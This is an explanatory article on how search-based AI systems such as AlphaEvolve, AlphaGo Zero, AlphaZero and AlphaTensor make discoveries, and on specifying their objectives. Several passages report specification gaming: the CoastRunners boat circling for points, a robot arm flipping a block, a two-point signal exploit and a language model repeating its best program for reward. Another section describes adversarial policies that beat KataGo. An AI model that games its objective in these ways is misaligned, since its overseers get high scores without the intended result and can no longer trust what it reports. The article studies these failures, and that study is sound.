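# Superhuman discovery by search-based AI systems and the problem of specifying their objectives

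## How a search system makes a discovery, and what humans must decide first

A search-based AI system solves a problem by producing many candidate solutions, scoring each one, and building on the best. A candidate can be a move in a board game, a computer program, a mathematical proof, a chip layout or a crystal structure. Systems of this kind have found results that no person had published, including some on problems that specialists had studied for decades. The same procedure has also produced results that scored very well but were useless, because the score did not quite measure what its designers wanted.

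### The loop

Sander (2026), in *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing*, describes one of the plainest versions, about 400 lines of Python on a home computer. The task is to place a given number of circles, of any sizes, inside a square of side 1 without overlaps, so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The script always holds one "champion", the best packing program so far. Each round runs like this:

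1. The script sends a language model the champion's code, a scoreboard and the last 12 ideas with their outcomes. The model writes a complete replacement program.
2. The script runs the new program on twelve versions of the task, from 26 circles to 114, with a limit of 120 seconds for each.
3. A separate checker tests every packing for overlaps and adds up the radii again.
4. If the total over the twelve versions beats the champion's total, the new program becomes the champion. Otherwise the script drops it. The idea and its result go into the history either way.

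Of fourteen proposals, eight became champion, five lost, and one contained no usable code. The total rose from 59.39 to 59.98. The first five rounds cost about $5 and produced nearly all of that gain. The other nine cost about $23 and added 0.02.

The systems in the later sections all run some version of this loop, but they differ in what generates the proposals and in what they carry over from one round to the next.

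### Three forms of search

Tree search suits problems in which a solution is a series of choices, as in a game. The current position is the root and each possible choice is a branch, which splits again at the next choice. The tree soon grows too large to explore in full, so the program needs a rule for where to spend its effort. A common one, UCT (upper confidence bounds applied to trees), picks the branch with the highest value of

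$$\bar v_i + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n_i}}$$

where $\bar v_i$ is the average score of the trials through branch $i$ so far, $n_i$ is the number of those trials, and $N$ is the number of trials through the parent. The left-hand term favours branches that have done well, the right-hand term favours branches that the program has hardly tried, and the designer sets the balance with $c$. After each trial the program updates the averages all the way back to the root. The method is not only for games: Farahbakhsh, Sela and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDiscover*, mention a system that arranges whole computer programs in such a tree.

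Reinforcement learning carries what was learned from one attempt to the next by changing the system itself. The system has a policy, a rule for choosing its next action, which today is usually a neural network. After the system acts, it receives a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make well-rewarded actions more likely. Checkers programs used a related method in the 1950s. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) describes how these programs gave numerical weights to things like pieces gained and mobility, then reviewed past games to find the weights that best matched the games that were won. After 10 to 20 hours of this training, they could beat the person who had programmed them.

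Evolutionary program search uses a language model to modify programs. The best-known system is Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve. *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) explains it with the problem of finding a network of 50 points that has as many links as possible but no triangles or loops of length four. The ordinary approach adds or removes one link at a time and keeps the changes that help. AlphaEvolve instead rewrites a program that generates the network. Calling a language model takes far more computation than changing a link, but many of the best mathematical objects have short descriptions as code while countless dead ends do not, so searching over programs avoids many of them.

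AlphaEvolve usually evolves programs that themselves search. Each program gets a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best object found so far, and is scored on what it finds. One slow call to the model can then set off millions of quick trials.

A search that keeps a population of programs must also choose which one to rewrite next. Always choosing the best one tends to get the search stuck. One option in *ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025) is to rank the programs from best to worst and pick the one at rank $r$ with probability proportional to $r^{-\alpha}$. At $\alpha = 0$ every program is equally likely to be picked, and as $\alpha$ grows the choice narrows to the top one.

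Systems can combine these forms. In *ThetaEvolve*, Wang, Su and colleagues (2025) run an evolutionary program search and use the same scores as rewards to train the language model that writes the programs. They had to penalize the model for submitting a program already in the collection, because it could otherwise have earned a high reward by repeating the best program so far.

### What people fix before the run

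Farahbakhsh and colleagues put the general problem in a form that fits on one line: find

$$x^* = \arg\max_{x \in X} E(x) \quad \text{using at most } B \text{ evaluations.}$$

Here $X$ is the search space, everything the system can propose; $E$ is the evaluator, which scores candidates; and $B$ is the budget. People choose all three. They also choose an objective, the quantity that $E$ is supposed to compute, which is meant to serve their intended goal. Neither the objective nor the goal appears in the formula, and the search receives only the numbers that $E$ returns.

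The search space limits what the system can discover. FunSearch, the predecessor of AlphaEvolve, evolved a single function of up to 10 or 20 lines, while AlphaEvolve can rewrite a file of several hundred lines. A wider space contains better solutions, but also more ways to score well without solving the problem.

Choosing an objective can be awkward even when the goal is a plain number. In one problem that Georgiev and colleagues tried, the aim was to find a set of cylinders that all touch one another. Counting the touching pairs is the obvious way to score an attempt, but the count doesn't change until two cylinders meet, so it doesn't show whether the search is getting closer. A score based on the distances between the cylinders worked better and faster. This score is a proxy, an objective that stands in for a goal that is too slow, costly, vague or, as here, jumpy to use directly.

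The evaluator can be a program, a simulator, a laboratory experiment or a person. The budget can be a number of evaluations, a length of time or a sum of money. Comparing two systems means little unless they had the same budget.

People also contribute expertise, which the formula leaves out. Georgiev and colleagues found that expert advice in the prompt almost always led to significantly better results, and that AlphaEvolve did much better when a specialist in the problem used it. Farahbakhsh and colleagues reduce the human role somewhat by letting the AI system choose its own search strategy during the run, but people still supply the problem, the evaluator and the budget.

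### Goal, objective and evaluator in a small example

Circle packing shows how the intended goal, the objective and the evaluator can come apart. The goal is a real packing: 26 circles in a square, none overlapping. The objective says the same thing in symbols. Write $r_i$ for the radius of circle $i$, and $d_{ij}$ for the distance between the centres of circles $i$ and $j$. Then maximise $\sum_i r_i$ subject to

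$$d_{ij} \ge r_i + r_j \quad \text{for every pair of circles},$$

with each circle inside the square. So far nothing has gone missing. The evaluator is a program, though, and computers round their numbers, so two circles that touch exactly may appear to overlap by a hair. Programmers often allow for this with a tolerance. OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve, accepts overlaps of up to $10^{-6}$. AlphaEvolve's own checker accepts none. Wang and colleagues point out that these are, strictly, two different optimisation problems.

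The lenient checker lets every radius in a valid packing grow by half of $10^{-6}$, which adds $26 \times 0.0000005 = 0.000013$ to the score without improving the packing. Whether that matters depends on the size of the claimed improvement. The best human result that Wang and colleagues list is 2.634, AlphaEvolve reached 2.63586276, and their own system reached 2.63598308. Shrinking all 26 radii by a full $10^{-6}$ removes any overlap and lowers the score by 0.000026, much less than their lead of 0.00012 over AlphaEvolve, so that lead is real. Their lead over ShinkaEvolve's 2.63598283 is only 0.00000025. The tolerance alone can add about fifty times that much, so this lead is too small to show that their packing is better.

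A tolerance meant to allow for rounding can also become part of the task. *SpecEvo* (2026) applies the same kind of search to placing 21 circles in a rectangle. Its guidance for the search requires the centres of any two circles to be at least the sum of their radii apart "minus the tolerance, as the validator requires". A search that follows this guidance targets the evaluator's rule, which lets circles overlap by up to the tolerance.

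The harm here is tiny and easy to undo. Farahbakhsh and colleagues found a worse case among the standard test problems for these systems, a task that asks for a program to clean up a noisy signal. The evaluator never checked the length of the output. A candidate that returned just two data points scored 0.9259, well above any honest attempt. That was a gap between the objective and the evaluator, and a length check closed it. But the scoring formula also rewards smoothness, and the true signal has wiggles of its own, so the exact right answer scores only 0.727. All five systems in their comparison scored higher than that under the repaired evaluator, the best of them 0.7948. This gap lies between the goal and the objective, and no amount of care in programming the evaluator would remove it. (They left the formula alone to keep their scores comparable with earlier work.)

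### Specification gaming

Reaching a high score without meeting the intended goal is called specification gaming, or reward hacking. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, define it as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". A candidate that does this, like the two-point signal, is called an exploit.

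The standard illustration comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei. They trained a reinforcement learning system on the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. Players understand the aim to be finishing the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. Clark and Amodei used the score as the reward because they assumed it would reflect success in the race.

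The system found an isolated lagoon with three targets that reappear after a boat knocks them over. It learned to steer in a large circle, timed to hit all three just as they reappeared. The boat caught fire repeatedly, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but the system scored on average 20 percent higher than human players without needing to finish the race.

The game counted the points correctly, and the learning algorithm raised the score, as it was designed to do. The mistake was assuming that a higher score meant better racing, which had presumably been close enough to true for people who were trying to race. Clark and Amodei write that it is often too hard to specify exactly what one wants, so people use "imperfect but easily measured proxies".

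Until someone judges them, exploits and discoveries are the same kind of thing, high-scoring candidates that nobody expected. Krakovna and colleagues put both on one spectrum, with move 37, a celebrated surprise by the Go program AlphaGo, at the good end and a robot arm at the bad end. The arm's designers wanted it to put a red block on top of a blue one. They rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face, which it raised by turning the block upside down. Krakovna and colleagues add that they have no objective way to tell the two ends apart.

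Wiener saw the difficulty in 1960, with learning machines that played checkers as his main evidence. He imagined a machine that learns to conduct a war from a war game. If the game's rules for victory differ from what the country actually wants, the machine may win on points while the country is destroyed. He warned that people had better be quite sure that the purpose they put into a machine is "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it". His warning concerns machines that act so fast and so irrevocably that nobody can step in before the action is complete, a condition that quotations often omit. The boat in the video game CoastRunners does not meet that condition, so its failure was harmless.

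### Four tests for a superhuman discovery

"Superhuman discovery" can mean several things, and a result that deserves the name in a strong sense should pass four tests:

- Novelty: no human had the result before.
- Record: it beats the best human result on a stated measure.
- Verification: someone has checked it independently of the search that found it.
- Value: the measure reflects something that people want.

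A result passes the novelty test if nobody had it before, which is a much weaker standard than requiring that nobody could have found it. Javier Gómez-Serrano, one of the mathematicians who tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems, told Quanta Magazine in *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) that an expert might have obtained any one of the results in a few months. His team, who were not experts in many of the fields, needed a day or two for each. This is a striking gain in speed and breadth, but it isn't evidence that the system had an idea beyond human reach.

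How hard a record is to beat depends on how much effort people had put into it. For $28, Sander's system beat ten entries in Packomania, a public database of the best known packings, by 2.4 to 5.4 percent. But his results table shows that the simple program he started from had already beaten all ten before the language model proposed anything, and by his totals that program accounts for roughly three-quarters of the final gain. The old entries were probably weak. For 26 and 32 circles, the system matched the records or came within a millionth of them, but did not beat them.

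Sander handled verification well. His checker allows no overlap at all and shares no code with the programs it checks, and Packomania accepted the packings. Rerunning the original evaluator would not have been enough, because any exploit that got past it the first time would get past it again.

The value test exists because of cases like CoastRunners. The boat scored well above human players, its strategy surprised the people who trained it, and anyone can read the points off the screen, so the result comes close to passing the other tests. But the strategy is worthless as a way to race. Krakovna and colleagues note, however, that the loophole is a perfectly good answer for a researcher who uses a game only to find out how well an algorithm can raise a score. So nobody can apply the value test until someone has said what they wanted the result for.

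## Go and chess, where the objective is exact

The rules of Go and chess determine who has won, and a short program can apply them to any finished game. The program measures exactly what a player trying to win wants, so nobody has to invent a score. If a search system still goes wrong, the cause can't be a badly chosen score for the game.

The exact score is known only when the game is over. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 by 19 grid, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones by enclosing them. Chess has about $10^{47}$ possible positions and Go has about $10^{172}$, according to *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning in games. No program can follow every line of play to the end, so it needs a way to estimate who is winning partway through.

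Traditional chess programs used a proxy for this. The 2016 version of Stockfish, a leading program, still relied on a weighted sum of hand-made features, as the early checkers programs had. Nobody found a formula of this kind that worked well for Go. The programs described here learned their estimates from game results.

### AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero

DeepMind's AlphaGo had two neural networks. The policy network gave each possible move a probability. It first learned to predict the moves of human experts, and then improved by reinforcement learning. The value network estimated who would win from a given position, and it learned from games that the policy network had played against itself. During a match, a tree search used the policy network to pick out plausible moves. It evaluated the resulting positions with the value network and by playing them out quickly to the end with a cruder policy.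 AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015, and a later version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one in March 2016.

In 2017 Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, introduced AlphaGo Zero, which learned without any human games. It has a single network that takes a position and returns both a list of move probabilities $\mathbf p$ and a value $v$, its forecast of the result. The network starts with random weights, so its first games are nonsense. Before each move the program runs 1,600 simulations, and each simulation has three steps:

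1. Start from the current position and walk down the tree, always taking the move with the highest $Q + U$.
2. On reaching a position that is not yet in the tree, add it and run the network on it once.
3. Update the averages back up the path. A move's $Q$ is the average value of the simulations that have passed through it.

$U$ is an exploration bonus:

$$U = C\,\frac{P}{1+N}$$

Here $P$ is the probability the network initially gave the move, $N$ is the number of visits so far, and $C$ is the same for every move in the position. $C$ grows as the search goes on, so no move is permanently excluded. The rule resembles UCT, except that the network's initial probabilities determine which moves the search explores early.

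Suppose values run from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win, and hold $C$ at 2. Move A has $P = 0.6$, nine visits and an average value of 0.50. Its bonus is $2 \times 0.6 / 10 = 0.12$, for a total of 0.62. Move B looked unlikely at first, with $P = 0.1$, but its single visit returned 0.55. Its bonus is $2 \times 0.1 / 2 = 0.10$, for a total of 0.65, so the next simulation tries B. If that simulation returns 0.25, B's average drops to 0.40 and its bonus to 0.07, and the search goes back to A. If it returns 0.75, B's total rises to 0.72 and the search stays with B.

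After the simulations, the program picks each move with probability $\pi$ proportional to $N^{1/\tau}$, where $N$ is the move's visit count and the temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly the program favours the most visited move. With 1,200 visits for one move and 400 for another, $\tau = 1$ gives probabilities of 75 and 25 percent, and $\tau = 1/2$ gives 90 and 10 percent.

AlphaGo Zero plays both sides of each training game this way and stores every position with its search probabilities $\boldsymbol\pi$ and the eventual result $z$, which is +1 or −1 from the point of view of the player to move. Training then adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to reduce

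$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol\pi^{\top}\log \mathbf p + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term penalises a wrong forecast. If the player won and the network had predicted 0.2, the term is $0.8^2 = 0.64$. The second term is smallest when the network's move probabilities equal those of the search. If the search gives two moves probabilities of 75 and 25 percent, the term is 0.69 when the network assigned them 50 percent each and 0.56 when it matched the search. The third term keeps the weights small to prevent overfitting.

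So the network learns to give, without searching, the answer that the search needed 1,600 simulations to find. The next search starts from the improved network and finds better answers. The rules of winning enter only through $z$, but over millions of games that is enough to correct everything else.

### How strong these programs became

After 36 hours of training, the first AlphaGo Zero overtook the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, which had trained for months. To test how much human data helped, Silver and colleagues also trained a network with the same architecture to imitate human experts. This network predicted professional moves better, but the self-taught one was beating it within the first 24 hours of training.

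Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, then removed what was specific to Go to create AlphaZero, which allows for draws and no longer relies on the symmetry of the Go board. It learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go from the rules alone, with a separate training run for each. It surpassed the chess program Stockfish after 4 hours, the shogi program Elmo in under 2, and the Lee Sedol version of AlphaGo after 8. Those few hours took a large amount of computation, with 5,000 of Google's specialised chips generating the games.

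| Program | Opponent | Result over 100 games |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (3 days, 4.9 million games) | AlphaGo, Lee Sedol version | 100–0 |
| AlphaGo Zero (40 days, 29 million games, larger network) | AlphaGo Master | 89–11 |
| AlphaZero, chess | Stockfish | 28 wins, 72 draws |
| AlphaZero, shogi | Elmo | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses |
| AlphaZero, Go | AlphaGo Zero, 3-day version | 60–40 |

AlphaGo Master, in the second row, combined the newer algorithm with human data and won all 60 of its online games against top professionals. In 2017 it also beat Ke Jie, then the world's number one, 3–0. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* quotes Ke as saying that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go".

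AlphaZero beat Stockfish at chess while examining far fewer positions, about 80,000 a second against Stockfish's 70 million. Search still mattered a great deal. After 40 days of training, AlphaGo Zero had an Elo rating of 5,185, while its network playing without any search rated 3,055. On the Elo scale, a lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four. Very little of the method depends on the game, so DeepMind could later reuse it outside games, in AlphaTensor.

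No opponent in the table is human. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* notes that no human Go player has passed 3,900 Elo, and that a rating like 5,185 can only come from programs playing other programs, because people would lose every game. If a single number can capture a player's strength, the gap of 1,285 points gives a human rated 3,900 about one win in 1,600 games.

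### Move 37

The best-known discovery by any of these programs is AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game against Lee Sedol, on 10 March 2016. AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, higher than players were taught to go in that kind of position. The move baffled the commentators. It also puzzled Fan Hui, who had been advising the AlphaGo team since his own defeat, but after about ten seconds he saw how it worked with the black stones already on the board. AlphaGo won the game.

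AlphaGo had estimated a one in ten thousand chance that a human would play the move. Fan Hui said in a statement on Google Arts & Culture that it "goes against all conventional teaching" and that no experienced player would have chosen it. Lee Sedol had thought of AlphaGo as a machine that calculates probabilities, but the move changed his mind. "Surely, AlphaGo is creative," he concluded, as quoted by Google DeepMind.

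Move 37 counts as a discovery because it was good as well as unlikely. The one-in-ten-thousand figure, often treated as the whole argument, measures only how unlikely it was. The figure is a network's estimate rather than a count of human games, and beginners play unlikely moves all the time. It does help explain how AlphaGo found the move. The estimate presumably came from the policy network, which had learned from human games, and a move with such a low $P$ gets almost no exploration bonus. The search could choose it only because the positions it led to kept scoring well.

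Winning a game is weak evidence that any one move in it was good. Experts who have studied the move since think highly of it, and their opinion carries some weight because Go players can test an idea by using it. But AlphaGo Zero supplies better evidence that self-play goes beyond human knowledge. Over centuries, players have worked out standard sequences for the corners of the board, called joseki. AlphaGo Zero found several of them unaided during training. At 47 hours it favoured one that professionals also play, and it later dropped that one for a variation that nobody had known. It also learned in a different order from people. Ladders, which are capture sequences that can run across the whole board, are among the first things human beginners learn, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only late in training.

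### What people learned from the programs

People would gain little by copying the new moves if the moves were only good for a machine that can follow them up with superhuman accuracy. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) tested this on 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021, taken from the first 60 moves of each game. They scored each move with KataGo, a free program that learns much as AlphaZero does, by comparing the player's chance of winning after the move with the chance after KataGo's choice. They also recorded how early each game's sequence of moves first differed from those of all earlier games.

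The quality of play hardly changed for 66 years and then climbed steeply after 2016–2017. Players also began to depart from known sequences of moves earlier in the game. In a regression connecting the two changes, familiar moves improved by 0.60 points on the quality index after superhuman programs arrived, and novel moves improved by 1.11. Novel moves had previously been 0.61 points worse than familiar ones on average, and afterwards they were only 0.09 worse. By 2021, professionals lost almost nothing by trying something new, though novelty was still not an advantage in itself.

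Players memorising the programs' moves can't explain much of the rise, which held up in several checks by Shin and colleagues. It remained after they dropped the roughly 40 percent of human moves that matched KataGo's choice. It also appeared in moves 21 to 50, even though 99 percent of games have left all known sequences by move 21, and in replies to an opponent who had just departed from KataGo's preferred line.

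*Computers and chess masters*, a review of research on elite players, describes a natural experiment suggesting that the programs caused the improvement, which timing alone wouldn't prove. Go players serving in the Korean army had no access to the new programs, and they did not improve significantly while their peers did. The review also reports that younger players gained considerably more than older ones.

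Go players had to work out the lessons for themselves, but Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to extract them from inside the chess program. They took positions in which AlphaZero's search preferred one line of play to another and recorded the network's activity along both lines. Then they looked for a direction in that activity that scored the preferred line higher at every step. They represented this direction as a vector with as few non-zero entries as possible and called it a concept.

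Most of these vectors were useless, so Schut and colleagues filtered them in two steps. For the concept each vector represented, they took an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero that seldom chose the final version's move in positions illustrating it. They trained the weaker version on some of those positions, tested it on others, and discarded the concepts it failed to learn, which were 97.6 percent of the total. They then removed 27.1 percent of the remaining concepts because patterns in human games could describe them about as well as patterns in AlphaZero's games could.

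Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, then tried puzzles built from the surviving concepts. They first solved a set unaided, next studied AlphaZero's answers to that set, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Their scores went from 0 to 5 out of 12, from 4 to 7 out of 12, from 3 to 5 out of 12, and from 6 out of 16 to 7 out of 15. Their combined score rose from 25 to 47 percent. Of 13 concepts, the players improved on eight, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

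In one puzzle, a grandmaster put White's bishop on e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first plays it to g5, which tempts Black to chase it away with a pawn, and then moves it back to e3. A few moves later White can give up the queen and stand better, a sacrifice that would lose if the pawn's advance had not slightly weakened the shelter of Black's king.

These results are encouraging but limited. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept and concede that the first round may have taught the players to look for odd-looking moves. They ruled out the equivalent explanation for the weaker AlphaZero by also training it on randomly chosen positions, but they describe no such comparison for the grandmasters. However, the scoring may have been too harsh. In the 2023 preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, they mention that players often wrote down AlphaZero's move in the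 final round and then chose a different one, which counted as wrong.

### How weak opponents beat a superhuman program

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tried to find an opponent that could beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained their attacker much as AlphaZero is trained, but on games against a frozen copy of KataGo, so that it learned to beat this one opponent. The researchers could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights. During its search, the attacker used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

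The first attacker won 99.9 percent of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13 percent of the computing used to train KataGo. It won on a scoring technicality. It secured a small corner and scattered hopeless stones through KataGo's much larger territory. When KataGo passed, the attacker passed too, which ended the game. People would normally remove the hopeless stones before counting, but the computer rules that KataGo had trained under count the board as it stands, so those stones kept KataGo from scoring that territory. One could fairly object that this is a quirk of the rules and reveals little about Go. When Wang and colleagues stopped KataGo from passing too early, this attacker lost all 1,000 test games.

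The second attacker, which is harder to dismiss, lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures it. The attacker won 97.3 percent of 1,000 games against KataGo running 4,096 simulations per move, a setting at which KataGo is already well beyond the best humans. When KataGo ran ten million simulations per move, which takes over an hour on good home hardware, the attacker still won 72 percent of 50 games. Through most of a lost game, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99 percent, and it often detects the danger only one move before the ring is captured.

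The attacker is bad at Go and loses to human amateurs, yet it beats KataGo, which beats everyone else. A single rating per player cannot describe this cycle. One of Wang's co-authors, an expert player, studied the attacker's games and then used its strategy himself, without computer help. He won more than 90 percent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would be practically certain to beat anyone.

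How can a program trained on an exact score have such a hole in it? Write $W(x, y)$ for the average result of player $x$ against player $y$. The rules fix the result of every single game, but they leave open which opponents to play. Self-play improves $W(x, x')$, where $x'$ is a recent copy of $x$. A sound player needs a good result against the worst opponent it could meet,

$$\min_y W(x, y).$$

Mathematicians have proved that, in idealised forms of self-play, learning to beat copies of itself leads a system to play well against any opponent. Real training has no such guarantee. If neither copy of KataGo tends to build large rings of stones, neither loses games by misjudging them, so training doesn't correct the mistake. Self-play is therefore also a proxy, because it tests the system only against copies of itself.

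KataGo was not gaming its objective here. The attacker was a search system with its own exact objective, to beat KataGo, and it discovered a weakness that, as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited, even though Go players had used KataGo heavily for about three years.

KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of the training games, 0.08 percent at first, from positions with such rings. The original attacker soon stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained it further against the repaired program, after which it won 47 percent of games. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this repair and two other defenses. In one, KataGo and an attacker took turns training against each other for nine rounds. For the other, they built a new Go program around a vision transformer,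 in case the weakness came from the way the usual type of network processes the board in small patches.

| Defence | Attack | Simulations per move for the defender | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, December 2023 | new attack without a ring | 512 | 91% |
| Training on ring positions, December 2023 | ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training on ring positions, May 2024 | ring | 65,536 | 56% |
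| Nine rounds of attack and repair | ring, by the last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and repair | ring, by a newly trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The attack in the first row makes KataGo give away two stones. KataGo then can't capture one in return, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position.

Attacks on repaired programs generally took more computing than the first ones did, and the newly trained attacker in the fifth row won only 4 percent of games once the defender ran 4,096 simulations per move. But each repair mostly taught the program to recognise rings it had already seen. Tseng and colleagues note that the variants look much alike to a person and are about equally easy to defend against. The programs, however, treated a ring with a different group of stones inside it as a new problem.

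Because the transformer was vulnerable to the same attack, Tseng and colleagues think self-play is the most likely cause, since a player that plays only against copies of itself has little incentive to explore. They suggest training against a varied population of opponents, or finding ways to generate attacks with less computing. In their nine-round experiment, generating the attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to defend against them.

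## Matrix multiplication, where the count is exact but is not speed

AlphaTensor, which DeepMind published in 2022, uses AlphaZero's method to search for ways to multiply matrices using as few multiplications as possible. There is no opponent in this problem, so a weakness like KataGo's can't arise. One good method is enough, a computer can check it exactly, and anyone can count its multiplications. But most people who multiply matrices want the result quickly, and a method with fewer multiplications is not always faster.

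A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers. To find the entry in row $i$ and column $j$ of the product $AB$, one multiplies each number in row $i$ of $A$ by the matching number in column $j$ of $B$ and adds up the results. The product of two $N \times N$ matrices has $N^2$ entries, and each entry takes $N$ multiplications, so this school method needs $N^3$ multiplications. Neural networks and scientific computing depend heavily on matrix multiplication.

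### Strassen's seven products

For two 2×2 matrices the school method takes eight multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed that seven are enough:

$$\begin{aligned}
p_1 &= (a_{11}+a_{22})(b_{11}+b_{22}) & p_5 &= (a_{11}+a_{12})\,b_{22}\\
p_2 &= (a_{21}+a_{22})\,b_{11} & p_6 &= (a_{21}-a_{11})(b_{11}+b_{12})\\
p_3 &= a_{11}(b_{12}-b_{22}) & p_7 &= (a_{12}-a_{22})(b_{21}+b_{22})\\
p_4 &= a_{22}(b_{21}-b_{11})
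\end{aligned}$$

The four entries of the product are then

$$\begin{aligned}
c_{11} &= p_1+p_4-p_5+p_7 & c_{12} &= p_3+p_5\\
c_{21} &= p_2+p_4 & c_{22} &= p_1-p_2+p_3+p_6
\end{aligned}$$

The easiest entry to check is $c_{12}$. Adding $p_3 = a_{11}b_{12} - a_{11}b_{22}$ to $p_5 = a_{11}b_{22} + a_{12}b_{22}$ cancels $a_{11}b_{22}$ and leaves $a_{11}b_{12} + a_{12}b_{22}$, which is the correct value of $c_{12}$.

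The scheme needs 18 additions and subtractions where the school method needs 4, so it is a poor bargain for a 2×2 table of numbers. It pays off when the entries are themselves large matrices. Cut an $N \times N$ matrix into four square blocks, and the formulas still hold with blocks in place of numbers. Adding two blocks takes only $(N/2)^2$ operations, while multiplying them by the school method takes $(N/2)^3$ multiplications, so saving one block product is worth many extra additions. Each of the seven block products can use the same trick again. For matrices of size 1,024, ten rounds of halving lead to $7^{10}$, or about 282 million, multiplications instead of $8^{10}$, about 1.07 billion. In general the number is

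$$7^{\log_2 N} = N^{\log_2 7} \approx N^{2.807}.$$

In the same way, any scheme that multiplies $n \times n$ matrices with $R$ multiplications, and also works on blocks, gives an exponent of $\log_n R$. Applying Strassen's scheme twice multiplies 4×4 matrices with $7 \times 7 = 49$ multiplications, which gives the same exponent, 2.807. A scheme with 48 would lower the exponent, which is why specialists care about saving a single multiplication.

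### A game for one player

AlphaTensor needs the problem posed as a game. *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* (Fawzi, Balog and colleagues, 2022) starts from a three-dimensional table, or tensor, $T$. It has one cell for every combination of an entry of $A$, an entry of $B$ and an entry of their product $C$. The cell holds 1 if the product of the first two entries is a term in the sum that gives the third, and 0 otherwise. For 2×2 matrices, $T$ has 64 cells, eight of which hold a 1.

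A move stands for one multiplication. The player chooses three lists of coefficients: $u$ for the combination of entries of $A$, $v$ for the combination of entries of $B$, and $w$ for where the result goes in $C$. Together they define a table $u \otimes v \otimes w$, with the value $u_i v_j w_k$ in cell $(i,j,k)$. Mathematicians call this a rank-one term. A scheme with $R$ multiplications is correct exactly when its terms add up to $T$:

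$$T = \sum_{r=1}^{R} u^{(r)} \otimes v^{(r)} \otimes w^{(r)}.$$

Strassen's $p_3$, for instance, multiplies $a_{11}$ by $b_{12}-b_{22}$ and is added to both $c_{12}$ and $c_{22}$. Its term has four non-zero cells, and only the one for $a_{11}b_{12}$ in $c_{12}$ belongs in $T$. The other six terms have to cancel the remaining three cells.

The game starts with $T$, and each move subtracts a rank-one term. The player's goal is to reach a table of zeros in as few moves as possible. Each move earns a reward of −1, so the total reward for a solved game is minus the number of multiplications. The number of moves is limited, and a player that reaches the limit without solving the game receives a further penalty, based on an upper bound on how many more moves the remaining table would need. Without that penalty, a player that ran out of moves would score the same as one that solved the game on the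 last permitted move.

Fawzi and colleagues restricted the coefficients to a small set of whole numbers, such as −2 to 2. Nothing gets rounded, so the evaluator needs no tolerance like the one in circle packing, and a table of zeros proves that the scheme works for all matrices of that size. However, the restriction would exclude any better scheme that needs other coefficients.

Most sizes of the problem allow more than $10^{12}$ possible moves at each step, against a few hundred in Go. AlphaTensor's network therefore proposes a sample of moves for the tree search to consider. Fawzi and colleagues made three other changes that suit a puzzle better than a contest:

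- The search values a position by the good outcomes it might lead to rather than the average one, since nothing in the game is random and a single short solution is enough.
- The network also trains on 5 million made-up puzzles. Breaking a table into rank-one terms is hard, but adding random terms together to make a table with a known answer is easy.
- The system plays the same problem in about 100,000 different coordinate systems. A short solution in any one of them converts into a solution of the original.

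### What AlphaTensor found, and a lighter method

AlphaTensor's best-known result is a scheme for multiplying 4×4 matrices with 47 multiplications. It works only in arithmetic modulo 2, where the only numbers are 0 and 1 and $1+1=0$, and gives an exponent of 2.778. In ordinary arithmetic, the system found more than 14,000 essentially different schemes for 4×4 matrices with 49 multiplications, but none with 48. It did reduce the count for multiplying a 4×5 matrix by a 5×5 matrix from 80 to 76. By combining its schemes for small matrices, Fawzi and colleagues improved the records for more than 70 larger sizes.

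Fawzi and colleagues also used AlphaTensor to search for ways to multiply a vector by a skew-symmetric matrix, one whose entries change sign when reflected across the diagonal. They noticed a pattern in its solutions for small sizes and proved that it works for every size $n$. The resulting method takes $(n-1)(n+2)/2$ multiplications. For large $n$, this is about half as many as the best earlier method took, and no method can do substantially better.

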